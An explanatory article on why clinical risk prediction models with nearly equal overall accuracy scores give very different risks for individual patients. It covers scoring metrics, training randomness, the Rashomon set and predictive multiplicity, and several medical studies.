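# Why clinical risk models with similar overall accuracy disagree about individual patients

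## How clinical risk models are scored, and what the scores leave open

A clinical risk model estimates the probability, called the *predicted risk*, that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event, such as death in hospital, kidney injury or an unplanned admission. Developers fit the model to the health records of past patients whose outcomes are known, then apply it to new patients. The inputs come from the patient's record and can include age, diagnoses, blood results and vital signs. Some models are regression equations with a handful of inputs, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Clinicians usually treat, test or flag patients whose predicted risk is above a *decision threshold*. For instance, the ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*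 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as a common threshold for choosing more extensive surgery.

Developers judge a model by an *overall score*, meaning any measure of performance computed over a whole test set of patients whose data were not used in training. Two models with nearly the same score may be interchangeable for a population but can still differ a great deal on one patient. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) includes a diagram of a patient whom equally valid models place at low, medium and high risk, which lead to recommendations of monitoring, hospital admission and transfer to intensive care, respectively. Researchers trace such disagreements to chance in training, too little data, or systematic differences between kinds of model, and some argue that there is no fixed individual risk for the models to agree on. A small example shows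 how models can disagree about individual patients and still have similar overall scores.

### What the overall scores measure

In an invented example, three of ten patients have the outcome, and Model A ranks those three 1st, 3rd and 6th.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk, model A | Predicted risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | no | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | yes | 0.40 | 0.25 |
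| 4 | no | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 7 | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 8 | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | no | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | no | 0.04 | 0.04 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above a random patient without it. Medical papers often call it the C statistic. Pairing each of the three patients here who had the outcome with each of the seven who did not gives 21 pairs. Under model A, patient 1 ranks above all seven patients without the outcome, patient 3 above six of them and patient 6 above four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

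*AUPR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging patients. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The usual approximation of AUPR is *average precision*, the mean of the precision values at each position in the ranking where a patient with the outcome appears. For model A, that is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72.

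Many researchers prefer AUPR when the outcome is rare, because AUROC can be high even when most flagged patients don't have the outcome. Suppose 100 patients out of 10,000 have the outcome, and a threshold catches 80 of them while also flagging 5% of the other 9,900. Catching 80% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate is a good result in AUROC terms. But 5% of 9,900 is 495 people, so only 80 of the 575 flagged patients, about 14%, have the outcome. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, illustrates this with a cancer screening programme in which the AUROC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32.

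The preference is contested. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, proved that the two scores weigh ranking mistakes differently, and that rarity by itself does not make AUPR the better choice. In the ten-patient example, correcting the order of either patients 2 and 3, near the top of model A's list, or patients 5 and 6, in the middle, lifts the AUROC from 17/21 to 18/21. Average precision rises from 0.72 to 0.83 with the first correction, but only to 0.76 with the second. AUPR therefore suits a setting where false alarms are a heavy burden and staff can follow up only the top of the list. For early cancer screening, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPR for medical models generally, because it depends on how common the outcome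 is and does not count the patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would change neither score, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold. *Calibration* (2019), by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, describes a similar real case. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in data on two million patients. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The Framingham model overestimated risk, which AUROC does not measure.

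*Calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies in groups of patients, is the property that the Framingham model lacked. The same paper sorts it into four levels of strictness:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration requires in addition that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average.
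- Moderate calibration requires that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome, and likewise at every other value.
- Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs, a goal that the paper calls utopic.

Only strong calibration would determine the prediction for a particular kind of patient, and test sets are far too small to check it. Model A is calibrated on average, since its mean prediction is 0.30 and three of the ten patients have the outcome. Its five highest predictions average 0.48, but two of those five patients have the outcome. Its five lowest average 0.12, and one of those five has it. Ten patients are too few to interpret these gaps. One suggested minimum for drawing a calibration curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

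Two further scores combine ranking and calibration, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Model A scores 0.139, while a model that gave everyone 0.30 would score 0.21. Brier scores depend on the event rate. Predicting the event rate for everyone scores 0.25 when half of patients have the outcome, 0.09 when a tenth do and just under 0.01 when one in a hundred do. *Log-loss* is the mean of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and for model A it is 0.416. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, because a patient's squared error can't exceed 1 but log-loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. This limits how far two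 excellent models can differ, though a sample of ten is too small for the limit to mean much.

### Exchanging predictions between patients

Model B in the table has the same ten predicted risks as model A but reassigns three of them, giving 0.90 to patient 6, 0.40 to patient 1 and 0.25 to patient 3. Patients with the outcome still rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, so the average precision is still 0.72 and the AUROC is still 17/21. The Brier score, log-loss and calibration in any grouping by predicted risk are also unchanged. But patient 6's predicted risk is 0.25 under model A and 0.90 under model B, so a clinician with a treatment threshold between those values would treat this patient if using model B but not if using model A.

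Each of these scores is calculated from pairs of predicted risks and outcomes, and does not depend on which patient each pair belongs to. Swapping predictions among patients with the same outcome leaves the same pairs, so it changes no overall score, including accuracy at any threshold and measures of clinical benefit that weigh true positives against false positives. For these ten patients, model A's predictions can be assigned in 3! × 7! = 30,240 ways that all give the same scores.

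Subgroup scores also use patient characteristics, such as sex. If patient 1 is a man and patient 6 a woman, the exchange changes the calibration within each sex. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) builds on this by comparing a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with a logistic regression, both trained to predict hospital deaths from the MIMIC-IV records, and looking for patient groups in which their AUROCs differ. Such checks can detect exchanges between groups, but exchanges within a group still leave the scores unchanged.

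The example is artificial because real models make predictions without access to the outcomes, so they cannot limit exchanges to patients who share an outcome. A model that raises its prediction for patient 6 also raises it for everyone with a similar record, including those who will stay well. If the rise is unwarranted, it worsens the model's Brier score in a large enough test set. The exchange therefore proves that models with equal scores can disagree widely on a given set of patients, but it doesn't show how real models come to differ, or how much they can differ when the test population is large.

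### Where chance enters the training of a network

Neural networks can differ unintentionally because training them involves random choices. A network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of patients, to lower a loss such as log-loss. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the random choices in training networks on tabular data, the form that most health records take. The software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the training data before each pass, which changes the batches. Many networks also use *dropout*, which guards against overfitting by setting the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training. Training random forests and boosted trees also involves random draws.

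A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Models that differ only in their seed are *replicas*, and the variation in one patient's predicted risk across replicas is *seed noise*.

Parallel hardware adds some randomness that a seed does not control. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in whatever order they finish. Computers round after every addition, so the order affects the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) by about one part in 10¹⁶. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies this failure of associativity as the root of the problem. These small differences can affect training noticeably. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor with all other randomness removed gave identical predictions, but on graphics processors the weights of supposedly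 identical runs diverged within 100 steps.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with the same randomness, changing only one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the accuracies were 41.3% and 30.9%. At the end they were 90.1% and 90.0%. Training amplifies any small difference until the two networks are distinct, then brings both to about the same accuracy. Pairs of runs in their experiments still gave different labels to about one test image in ten. Seed noise is a property of models more flexible than logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest level that a well-run fit reaches from any starting point.

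Researchers disagree on whether the source of the randomness matters. Summers and Dinneen found that starting weights, data order, random alterations of the images and low-level hardware operations all produced about the same variability. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks while varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout pattern. The starting weights often caused the most disagreement in predictions, and on tabular data they also caused the widest spread in accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because Apicella and colleagues saw the clearest differences between sources in small networks on tabular data, whereas Summers and Dinneen studied a deeper image network and a language model, where instability may hide those differences. None of the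 data sets were clinical.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates randomness in the training method from randomness in the hardware and software it runs on, and reports earlier work concluding that correcting one component alone does not reduce the overall variability. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) removed three sources of randomness together from a network that classifies heart rhythms, and obtained identical weights on every run. Shkolnikov notes that fixing a seed makes the random draw repeatable, but the model still depends on that draw. Even the fully deterministic method requires a choice of formula for the starting weights. Four formulas performed equally well on average, so a developer who uses one is choosing among equally good models.

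### How far apart two near-optimal models can be

Averaging two models turns out to reveal how much they can disagree. Let f₁ and f₂ be their predicted risks for a patient and y the outcome, and write a = f₁ − y and b = f₂ − y for the two errors. A model that predicts the average of f₁ and f₂ has the error (a + b)/2. Squaring it and rearranging gives

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The outcome cancels from a − b, which is just f₁ − f₂. Taking the mean over all patients, and writing D for the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, gives

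Brier(average) = [Brier(f₁) + Brier(f₂)]/2 − D/4.

The averaged model's Brier score equals the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared disagreement. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, call this the midpoint identity and trace it to a more general result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. The table confirms it. Models A and B differ by 0.50, 0.15 and 0.65 on the three patients with the outcome and agree on the rest, so D is 0.0695, and the averaged model scores 0.139 − 0.017 = 0.121. People usually read the identity as an argument for *ensembles*, several models whose predictions are combined. Eaton and colleagues turn it round and use it to limit disagreement:

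D = 2 × [Brier(f₁) + Brier(f₂) − 2 × Brier(average)].

The limit exists because the averaged model cannot score better than the best possible model, which predicts for each patient the true frequency p of the outcome among all patients with the same recorded inputs. A prediction f for such patients has an expected squared error of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) term does not depend on f, so a model's Brier score exceeds the best possible score by the mean of (f − p)².

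Suppose that two models each have a Brier score 0.0025 above the best possible. Averaging their predictions cannot beat the best possible score, so D, the mean squared difference between the models, is at most 2 × (0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.01, and the root mean square difference is at most 0.10, or 10 percentage points. It reaches that maximum when the models' errors are exactly opposite and their average is exactly right. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the mean squared errors add, so D is 0.005 and the root mean square difference is about 7 points. Errors that the two models share would reduce the difference further.

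The limit constrains predictions for individual patients less than it seems to, because a root mean square averages the disagreement over all patients. With the same D of 0.01, two models could agree perfectly on 96% of patients and differ by 50 percentage points on the other 4%. Each model would be off by 25 points for those patients, in opposite directions.

An excess of 0.0025 is also hard to detect. Nobody knows the best possible score, because nobody observes p, and the scores people can compute from test sets have sampling error. If a tenth of patients have the outcome and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, its Brier score on a test set of 2,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.005. Comparing two models on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, but it doesn't show how close either model's predictions are to p.

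Eaton and colleagues point out that two models with high Brier scores can still agree closely, provided the model that averages their predictions also has large errors. If an outcome is nearly unpredictable from the records, the best possible model may predict something close to the event rate for every patient, and good models will make similar predictions.

### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

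In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where models fit the same data equally well but explain it differently. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman was concerned about explanation, because when several models do equally well, nobody should infer how nature works from any one of them.

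Later authors turned the metaphor into a definition. Choose a class of models, a loss L such as the Brier score, and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in the class with

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε,

that is, all models whose overall score lies within the tolerance of the best one. The set depends on all three choices. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, argue for requiring closeness on several scores at once, since developers rarely select a model on one. For the tolerance, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, suggest the uncertainty in the best model's own score, which a developer can estimate by resampling the data.

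*Predictive multiplicity* means that models in the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term and its first measures, for yes-or-no predictions. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. The paper's smallest example has 100 people with two yes-or-no features, 25 people for each combination, and an outcome that occurs only in people with exactly one of the features. A linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four linear rules do this, each failing on a different combination, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them conflict on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity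 is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on which rule the developer picks.

Disagreement is less extreme in real data, but still substantial. In a widely used data set on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model at that level of accuracy was chosen. They also proved that the share of conflicting predictions between the best model and a rival, called discrepancy, cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance, which is the allowed gap between their error rates. When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, one must be wrong, so the conflicts cannot outnumber the two models' combined errors. A best model that errs on 10% of patients and a rival one point worse could therefore conflict on up to 21%. Unlike the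 Brier limit, this ceiling rises with errors that no model could avoid, because a yes-or-no prediction must choose one answer even for a patient whose risk is near one half.

Two models can make the same yes-or-no predictions and still give a person different risks. Watson-Daniels and colleagues constructed two models for 400 simulated cases, with log-losses of 0.41 and 0.42, AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89, and calibration errors of 17% and 16%. The models classify every case alike, but for one case, one model predicts a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a person's *viable prediction range* as the range from the lowest to the highest risk predicted by any model in the Rashomon set. A single odd model can widen this range, and *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) instead uses the span of the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks.

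Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network. Apicella and colleagues approximate it by training many networks and keeping those within the tolerance, which finds only the models that their training procedure reaches. A spread computed from these networks is therefore a lower bound on the spread across the whole set. The number of models in the set also doesn't reliably indicate how much they disagree. In several of their experiments, varying the starting weights left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order did, but the networks that remained disagreed more.

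A risk model can be near-optimal overall without being near-optimal for every group of patients. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) discusses an observation by Roth and colleagues that when two models disagree substantially across a group of patients, at least one of them must be suboptimal for that group. A developer can find out which if enough patients in the group have known outcomes. But a single patient's outcome is very little evidence for choosing between a prediction of 9% and one of 40%.

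### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

The expression (f − p)² + p(1 − p) contains two kinds of uncertainty that people tend to merge when they talk about risk. The term p(1 − p) is uncertainty about the outcome, which the machine learning literature calls *aleatoric*. Among patients with identical records, some will die and others will not, and even a perfect model could not predict which. The term (f − p)² reflects uncertainty about the model, called *epistemic*, and is the squared gap between the predicted risk and the correct one. Ganesh and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as what a developer can reduce with better data and algorithms, and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible once the inputs are fixed.

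Uncertainty about a patient's outcome and disagreement between models can each occur without the other. Ten replicas of a model might all give a patient a 0.50 risk of death, in which case the models agree fully but the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Another patient might receive 0.02 from one model and 0.30 from another. This patient will probably survive according to both estimates, but they differ by a factor of fifteen and fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold that a clinician may use.

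Predictive multiplicity covers only part of the uncertainty about the model. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish it from predictive uncertainty in the usual sense, which covers every model that is plausible given the data, including some too inaccurate to deploy. They also distinguish it from variance in the textbook statistical sense, which describes how one procedure's predictions change when the training data change. The change in a patient's predicted risk when the model is retrained on another sample of patients is *sampling variation*. Replicas are all trained on the same sample, so seed noise does not include sampling variation.

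A test set contains outcomes but not each patient's true risk, p, so it can't be used to separate a model's Brier score into the best possible score and the model's excess over it. However, the disagreement between two models sets a minimum for their average excess. By the averaging identity, this minimum is D/4, where D is the mean squared difference between their predictions, which can be computed without outcomes. If two mortality models differ by a root mean square of 10 percentage points, at least one of them has a Brier score 0.0025 or more above the best possible. Agreement doesn't show that either model is close to the best possible score, since two models trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

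## The view that disagreement is chance in training

The simplest explanation for disagreement between models with similar overall accuracy is that training is partly random. On this account, the same design and data set produce a range of predicted risks for each patient, one for each random seed, and a developer who trains a single network sees only one of them. The evidence comes from comparing replicas, which differ only in their seed, so any difference in a patient's predicted risk must come from chance. Three groups established this result in medicine between 2019 and 2022.

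### Two hundred networks predicting death in intensive care

*Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 patients from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital. The network was *recurrent*, meaning it processes a record in time order and carries a summary forward from each day to the next. It predicted death in hospital from drugs, laboratory results, clinical notes, age and gender. The team searched for the best settings, then trained 200 replicas with them.

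On the test set, the replicas had a mean AUPR of 0.389 (standard deviation 0.006) and a mean AUROC of 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003). They were well calibrated, with an average gap of under two percentage points between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A developer choosing by these scores could have chosen almost any of the 200 replicas. Yet for some patients, the predicted risk of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between replicas.

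That figure is the range of 200 predictions for a patient whose predictions varied unusually widely. If the predictions followed a bell curve, their range would be about 5.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be roughly 10 points. Most patients probably varied much less. Averaging the 200 predictions lowered the test log-loss from 0.2088 to 0.2051. As with the Brier score, the gain from averaging reflects how much the models disagree. For a patient with an average predicted risk of p, the expected gain is roughly V/[2p(1 − p)], where V is the variance of the predicted risk across runs. A gain of 0.0037 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for a patient at 10% risk and 4.3 points for one at 50%. Seed noise in this study was therefore modest on average, though very large for a few patients.

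To see whether the spread affected decisions, Dusenberry and colleagues gave each replica its own threshold, set so that the replica caught 70% of the deaths. A replica whose risks were all higher by the same amount would have a higher threshold and flag the same people, so any remaining disagreement comes from how the replicas rank patients. They illustrate the result with two patients. The replicas agreed on the decision for one and split over the other, whose treatment would have depended on the seed. Dusenberry and colleagues do not count how many patients had split decisions.

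Predictions varied more for patients who died than for those who survived. Variation also rose steadily with age and was slightly higher in women than in men. In each comparison, the group with the higher death rate had more variation, partly because a predicted risk near zero has little room to move. But patients with the same average prediction could have quite different standard deviations, so a clinician could not tell from one network's output how unstable it was.

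The team also computed AUPR separately for 3,089 male and 2,548 female cases in the validation set, the data kept aside for tuning. Across the 200 replicas, the two scores had a correlation of −0.44, so replicas that did better for male patients tended to do worse for female patients. The trade-off between the oldest quarter of adults and other age groups was weaker, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.37. Such trade-offs make the overall score vary less than the group scores. If overall AUPR were a plain average of two equally variable group scores, a correlation of −0.44 would make its standard deviation 53% of either group's, compared with 71% if the groups varied independently.

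Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of such swings in data on income, employment and photographs of faces. Over 50 runs, the gap in error rates between men and women varied as much when only the data order changed as when the starting weights changed too, but far less when only the starting weights changed. Apicella and colleagues had more often found the starting weights to matter most, but they studied disagreement in general, not gaps between groups. The gap also shifted from one pass through the data to the next within a single run, so which group has the lower error rate depends partly on when training stops.

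### Fifty runs of a chest X-ray network

In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) ran an experiment similar to the mortality study, but on images. They reproduced CheXNet, a network that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings on a chest X-ray, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. CheXNet starts as a network trained to classify everyday photographs, which developers then train further on X-rays, a step called fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the network 50 times on 78,468 X-rays and tested each resulting network on another 22,433. All 50 runs began from the same weights, so the seed changed only the order in which the network processed the training images.

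For each X-ray and each finding, Zech and colleagues compared the highest of the 50 probabilities with the lowest. The natural logarithm of their ratio averaged 2.45, which means the highest probability was typically about 11.6 times the lowest. They also ranked every prediction against all predictions for the same finding. An X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart on average. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia was at the 48th percentile in one run and the 95th in another.

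The findings differed a good deal, as the selection in the table shows. The last column gives the width of the interval that contained about 95% of the 50 AUROCs.

| Finding | Mean predicted probability | Standard deviation across runs | Highest ÷ lowest | Range in percentile rank | Spread of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 17.2% | 4.2 points | 4.1 | 43 | 0.009 |
| Effusion | 12.8% | 3.3 points | 11.2 | 31 | 0.004 |
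| Pneumothorax | 4.6% | 2.2 points | 24.4 | 47 | 0.012 |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 0.4 points | 6.5 | 45 | 0.023 |
| Hernia | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 16.2 | 49 | 0.067 |

A ratio of 11.6 often matters less than it sounds, because most of these probabilities are small and a change from 0.1% to 1.2% would rarely alter anyone's care. Percentile ranks avoid that problem, but where thousands of X-rays have nearly the same low probability, a tiny change moves an image past many others. The ratio also depends on the number of runs, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 50 values is wider than between two. If the logarithms of the probabilities followed a bell curve, a mean range of 2.45 over 50 runs would imply a standard deviation of 0.54, and the probabilities from two networks picked at random would typically differ by a factor of a little under two. That factor is a better estimate than 11.6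 of how much a prediction would have changed if a hospital's supplier had trained the model again.

Little of this showed in the overall scores. For most findings, the AUROC varied across seeds by about 0.01 to 0.02 on the full test set. Zech and colleagues also drew a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, about as many as a panel of radiologists could label by hand. On that set, the AUROC for pneumonia varied across seeds by 0.054, but the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a single network's AUROC was 0.137 wide. A developer with a test set of that size could not have distinguished the seed's effect on the score from sampling error.

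The team then split the 50 networks into five groups of ten and averaged the predictions within each group. The *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.543 for single networks to 0.169 for the averages. Because the replicas are independent draws from one procedure, averaging ten of them must divide their variation by about the square root of ten, which gives 0.172. Averaging reduces seed noise but leaves any variation that comes from the data and the design.

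Zech and colleagues worried that relying on a single network leaves patients' care to "a multi-dimensional coin flip", but they also pointed out that doctors are inconsistent. They cited a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of abdominal and pelvic scans 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time.

They suspected that networks starting from random weights would vary even more. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both with identical data order and no other randomness. Early in training from random weights, changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies reach distinct solutions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, but they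 also diverged when the change was large enough. A new data order disturbs every step of training instead of one, which may be why the fine-tuned X-ray networks still varied so much.

### Ten runs on Stanford's outpatient records

*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) simulated how a health system would use the predictions, which neither study above did. It used the records of 1.58 million Stanford patients. In the simulation, a care manager receives a list of the highest-risk patients on the first of each month and has time to contact only some of them. The models predicted four outcomes within 30 days: any emergency admission, and potentially preventable admissions for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes and heart failure. For each outcome, the team trained ten neural networks and ten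 logistic regressions, changing only the seed.

They used two measures of stability. The *top-K Jaccard index* compares the lists of the K highest-risk patients from two runs. It is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index ranges from 0, for two lists with no patients in common, to 1, for identical lists. Two lists of 100 patients that share 80 cover 120 patients in all, so their index is 80/120, or 0.67. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the team averaged the index over all of them.

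*Kendall's tau* compares the whole ranking. It takes every pair of patients and checks whether the two runs put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Without ties, two runs order a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs of patients differently. The table shows the mean tau across pairs of runs and the number of positive examples available for developing each model. The team built ensembles only for emergency admissions. There were ten, each averaging ten networks.

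| Outcome | Positive examples | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, networks | Tau, ensembles | AUPR, logistic regression | AUPR, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 104,123 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.073 | 0.086 |
| COPD | 1,228 | 0.927 | 0.954 | – | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Diabetes | 701 | 0.906 | 0.588 | – | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Heart failure | 2,369 | 0.987 | 0.885 | – | 0.016 | 0.017 |

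For emergency admissions, two networks ordered about 3% of patient pairs differently, and two ensembles about 1%. For diabetes, two networks ordered one pair in five differently. The team also computed a weighted tau that gives more weight to patients near the top of the list, because the order of people at very low risk hardly matters to a care manager. The weighting raised tau to 0.83 for the diabetes networks and to at least 0.97 for every other model.

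The lists overlapped more, as measured by the Jaccard index, for logistic regression than for networks on all four outcomes and at every list length. Short lists overlapped least, so instability matters most to a service that can contact few people. For emergency admissions, the ensembles' lists were more stable than those of either single model. Averaging left AUROC at 0.911 and raised AUPR only from 0.0843 to 0.0848.

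In the emergency model, the patients ranked highest also had the least stable predicted risks. This is compatible with the high weighted tau, because risks at the top of a list are far enough apart to shift by several points without changing the patients' order.

The seed also changed the gender and racial makeup of the group that received help. Across the ten emergency networks, the share of each gender on a list of 30 patients varied by up to 10.0 percentage points, or three people. With ensembles, this range fell to 4.9 points. The range also fell from 9.9 to 4.9 points for white patients, from 6.0 to 2.4 for Asian patients, and from 4.4 to 1.7 for Black patients. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues attribute the smaller ranges for Asian and Black patients to their smaller numbers in the data.

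### Why the overall scores barely move

Later papers found seed noise in other clinical settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), for example, reported it in models for acute kidney injury, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reported it in models for medical images. The amount differs between studies, but individual patients' predictions consistently vary more than overall accuracy scores do. There is a statistical explanation for this that is not specific to medicine.

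*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the errors of repeated runs behave approximately as if they were independent from one test example to the next. A run that happens to be wrong about one patient is then no more likely to be wrong about another, and over a large test set the lucky and unlucky changes largely cancel. This can be checked with the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, where two runs gave different labels to 10.7% of 10,000 test images. Suppose that in each case one run was right and the other wrong. The variance of a single image's correctness across runs is half the disagreement rate, so it averages 0.0535. If the images are independent, the variance of the accuracy is 0.0535/10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, compared with the observed 0.26.

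The cancellation requires many cases, so it fails for rare conditions. Shkolnikov trained networks with 20 seeds to recognise heart rhythms from electrocardiograms, and the AUROC averaged over all rhythms varied by 4.1 percentage points. For supraventricular arrhythmia, a group of abnormal rhythms, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Only 14 test recordings showed this arrhythmia, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 7 points, and three such moves would account for the whole range. Hernia, the rarest finding in the X-ray study, had the least stable AUROC there, probably for the same reason.

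Shkolnikov's experiment also removed one source of chance by replacing the random starting weights with ones computed from a formula. This reduced the instability, as the view predicts. The range for supraventricular arrhythmia fell from 20.2 to 11.5 points. For trigeminy, a rhythm with an extra beat in every three, it fell from 30.9 to 4.1 points, but that result could easily change because there were only two test cases.

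### How much of the disagreement the seed explains

The three founding studies show that chance in training is enough to produce large disagreements about some patients. They do not show that chance produces most of the disagreement between two models that a hospital might compare, which usually differ in design and training data as well as in seed. If chance were the only cause, averaging each model's predictions over many seeds would bring the two averages together. None of the three studies tested this, because each varied the seed while keeping the design and data fixed.

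A well-run logistic regression fit should give the same model every time, but the Stanford regressions varied. For diabetes, two runs ordered nearly 5% of patient pairs differently. The regressions began from zero weights and had no dropout, so the main source of randomness left was the order of the data. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained them with Adam, a stochastic optimiser that adjusts the weights after each small batch and can stop near the lowest loss without reaching it. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found that a logistic regression's predictions changed with the seed under a stochastic optimiser but not at all under a deterministic one. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a weight by one bit left linear models practically identical when they were trained with a suitable schedule.

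Some seed noise therefore comes from unfinished optimisation, and a developer can remove it by choosing another solver or training for longer. In the Stanford comparison, a deterministic solver would have given the regressions a tau of 1, so the study understates how much more stable logistic regression can be. We don't know how much of the networks' variation came from unfinished optimisation. Probably not all of it did, because networks have many distinct solutions that fit about equally well, and no solver finds the same one from every starting point.

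Most evidence on the relative size of seed noise comes from outside medicine. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) made many copies of a training set, randomly reweighted the examples in each, and trained a group of networks with different seeds on every copy. This let them split the uncertainty in a prediction into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the data, which remains after averaging over seeds. Across various classification tasks, the seeds usually accounted for the larger part. This is the best support for the view's claim about how much chance in training matters. But random reweighting only imitates drawing a new sample, and because all the networks in a comparison shared one design, the result does not cover differences between kinds of model.

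In Shkolnikov's electrocardiogram networks, by contrast, the choice of data split contributed more variation (a standard deviation of 0.012) than the order of the batches (0.005). These figures measure performance rather than individual predictions, and a new split can change the test patients as well as the training patients, so they do not contradict Jain and Bates. Miller and Blume compared the effects of changing the random seed and resampling the training data on predictions for individual heart attack patients, which the founding studies did not do.

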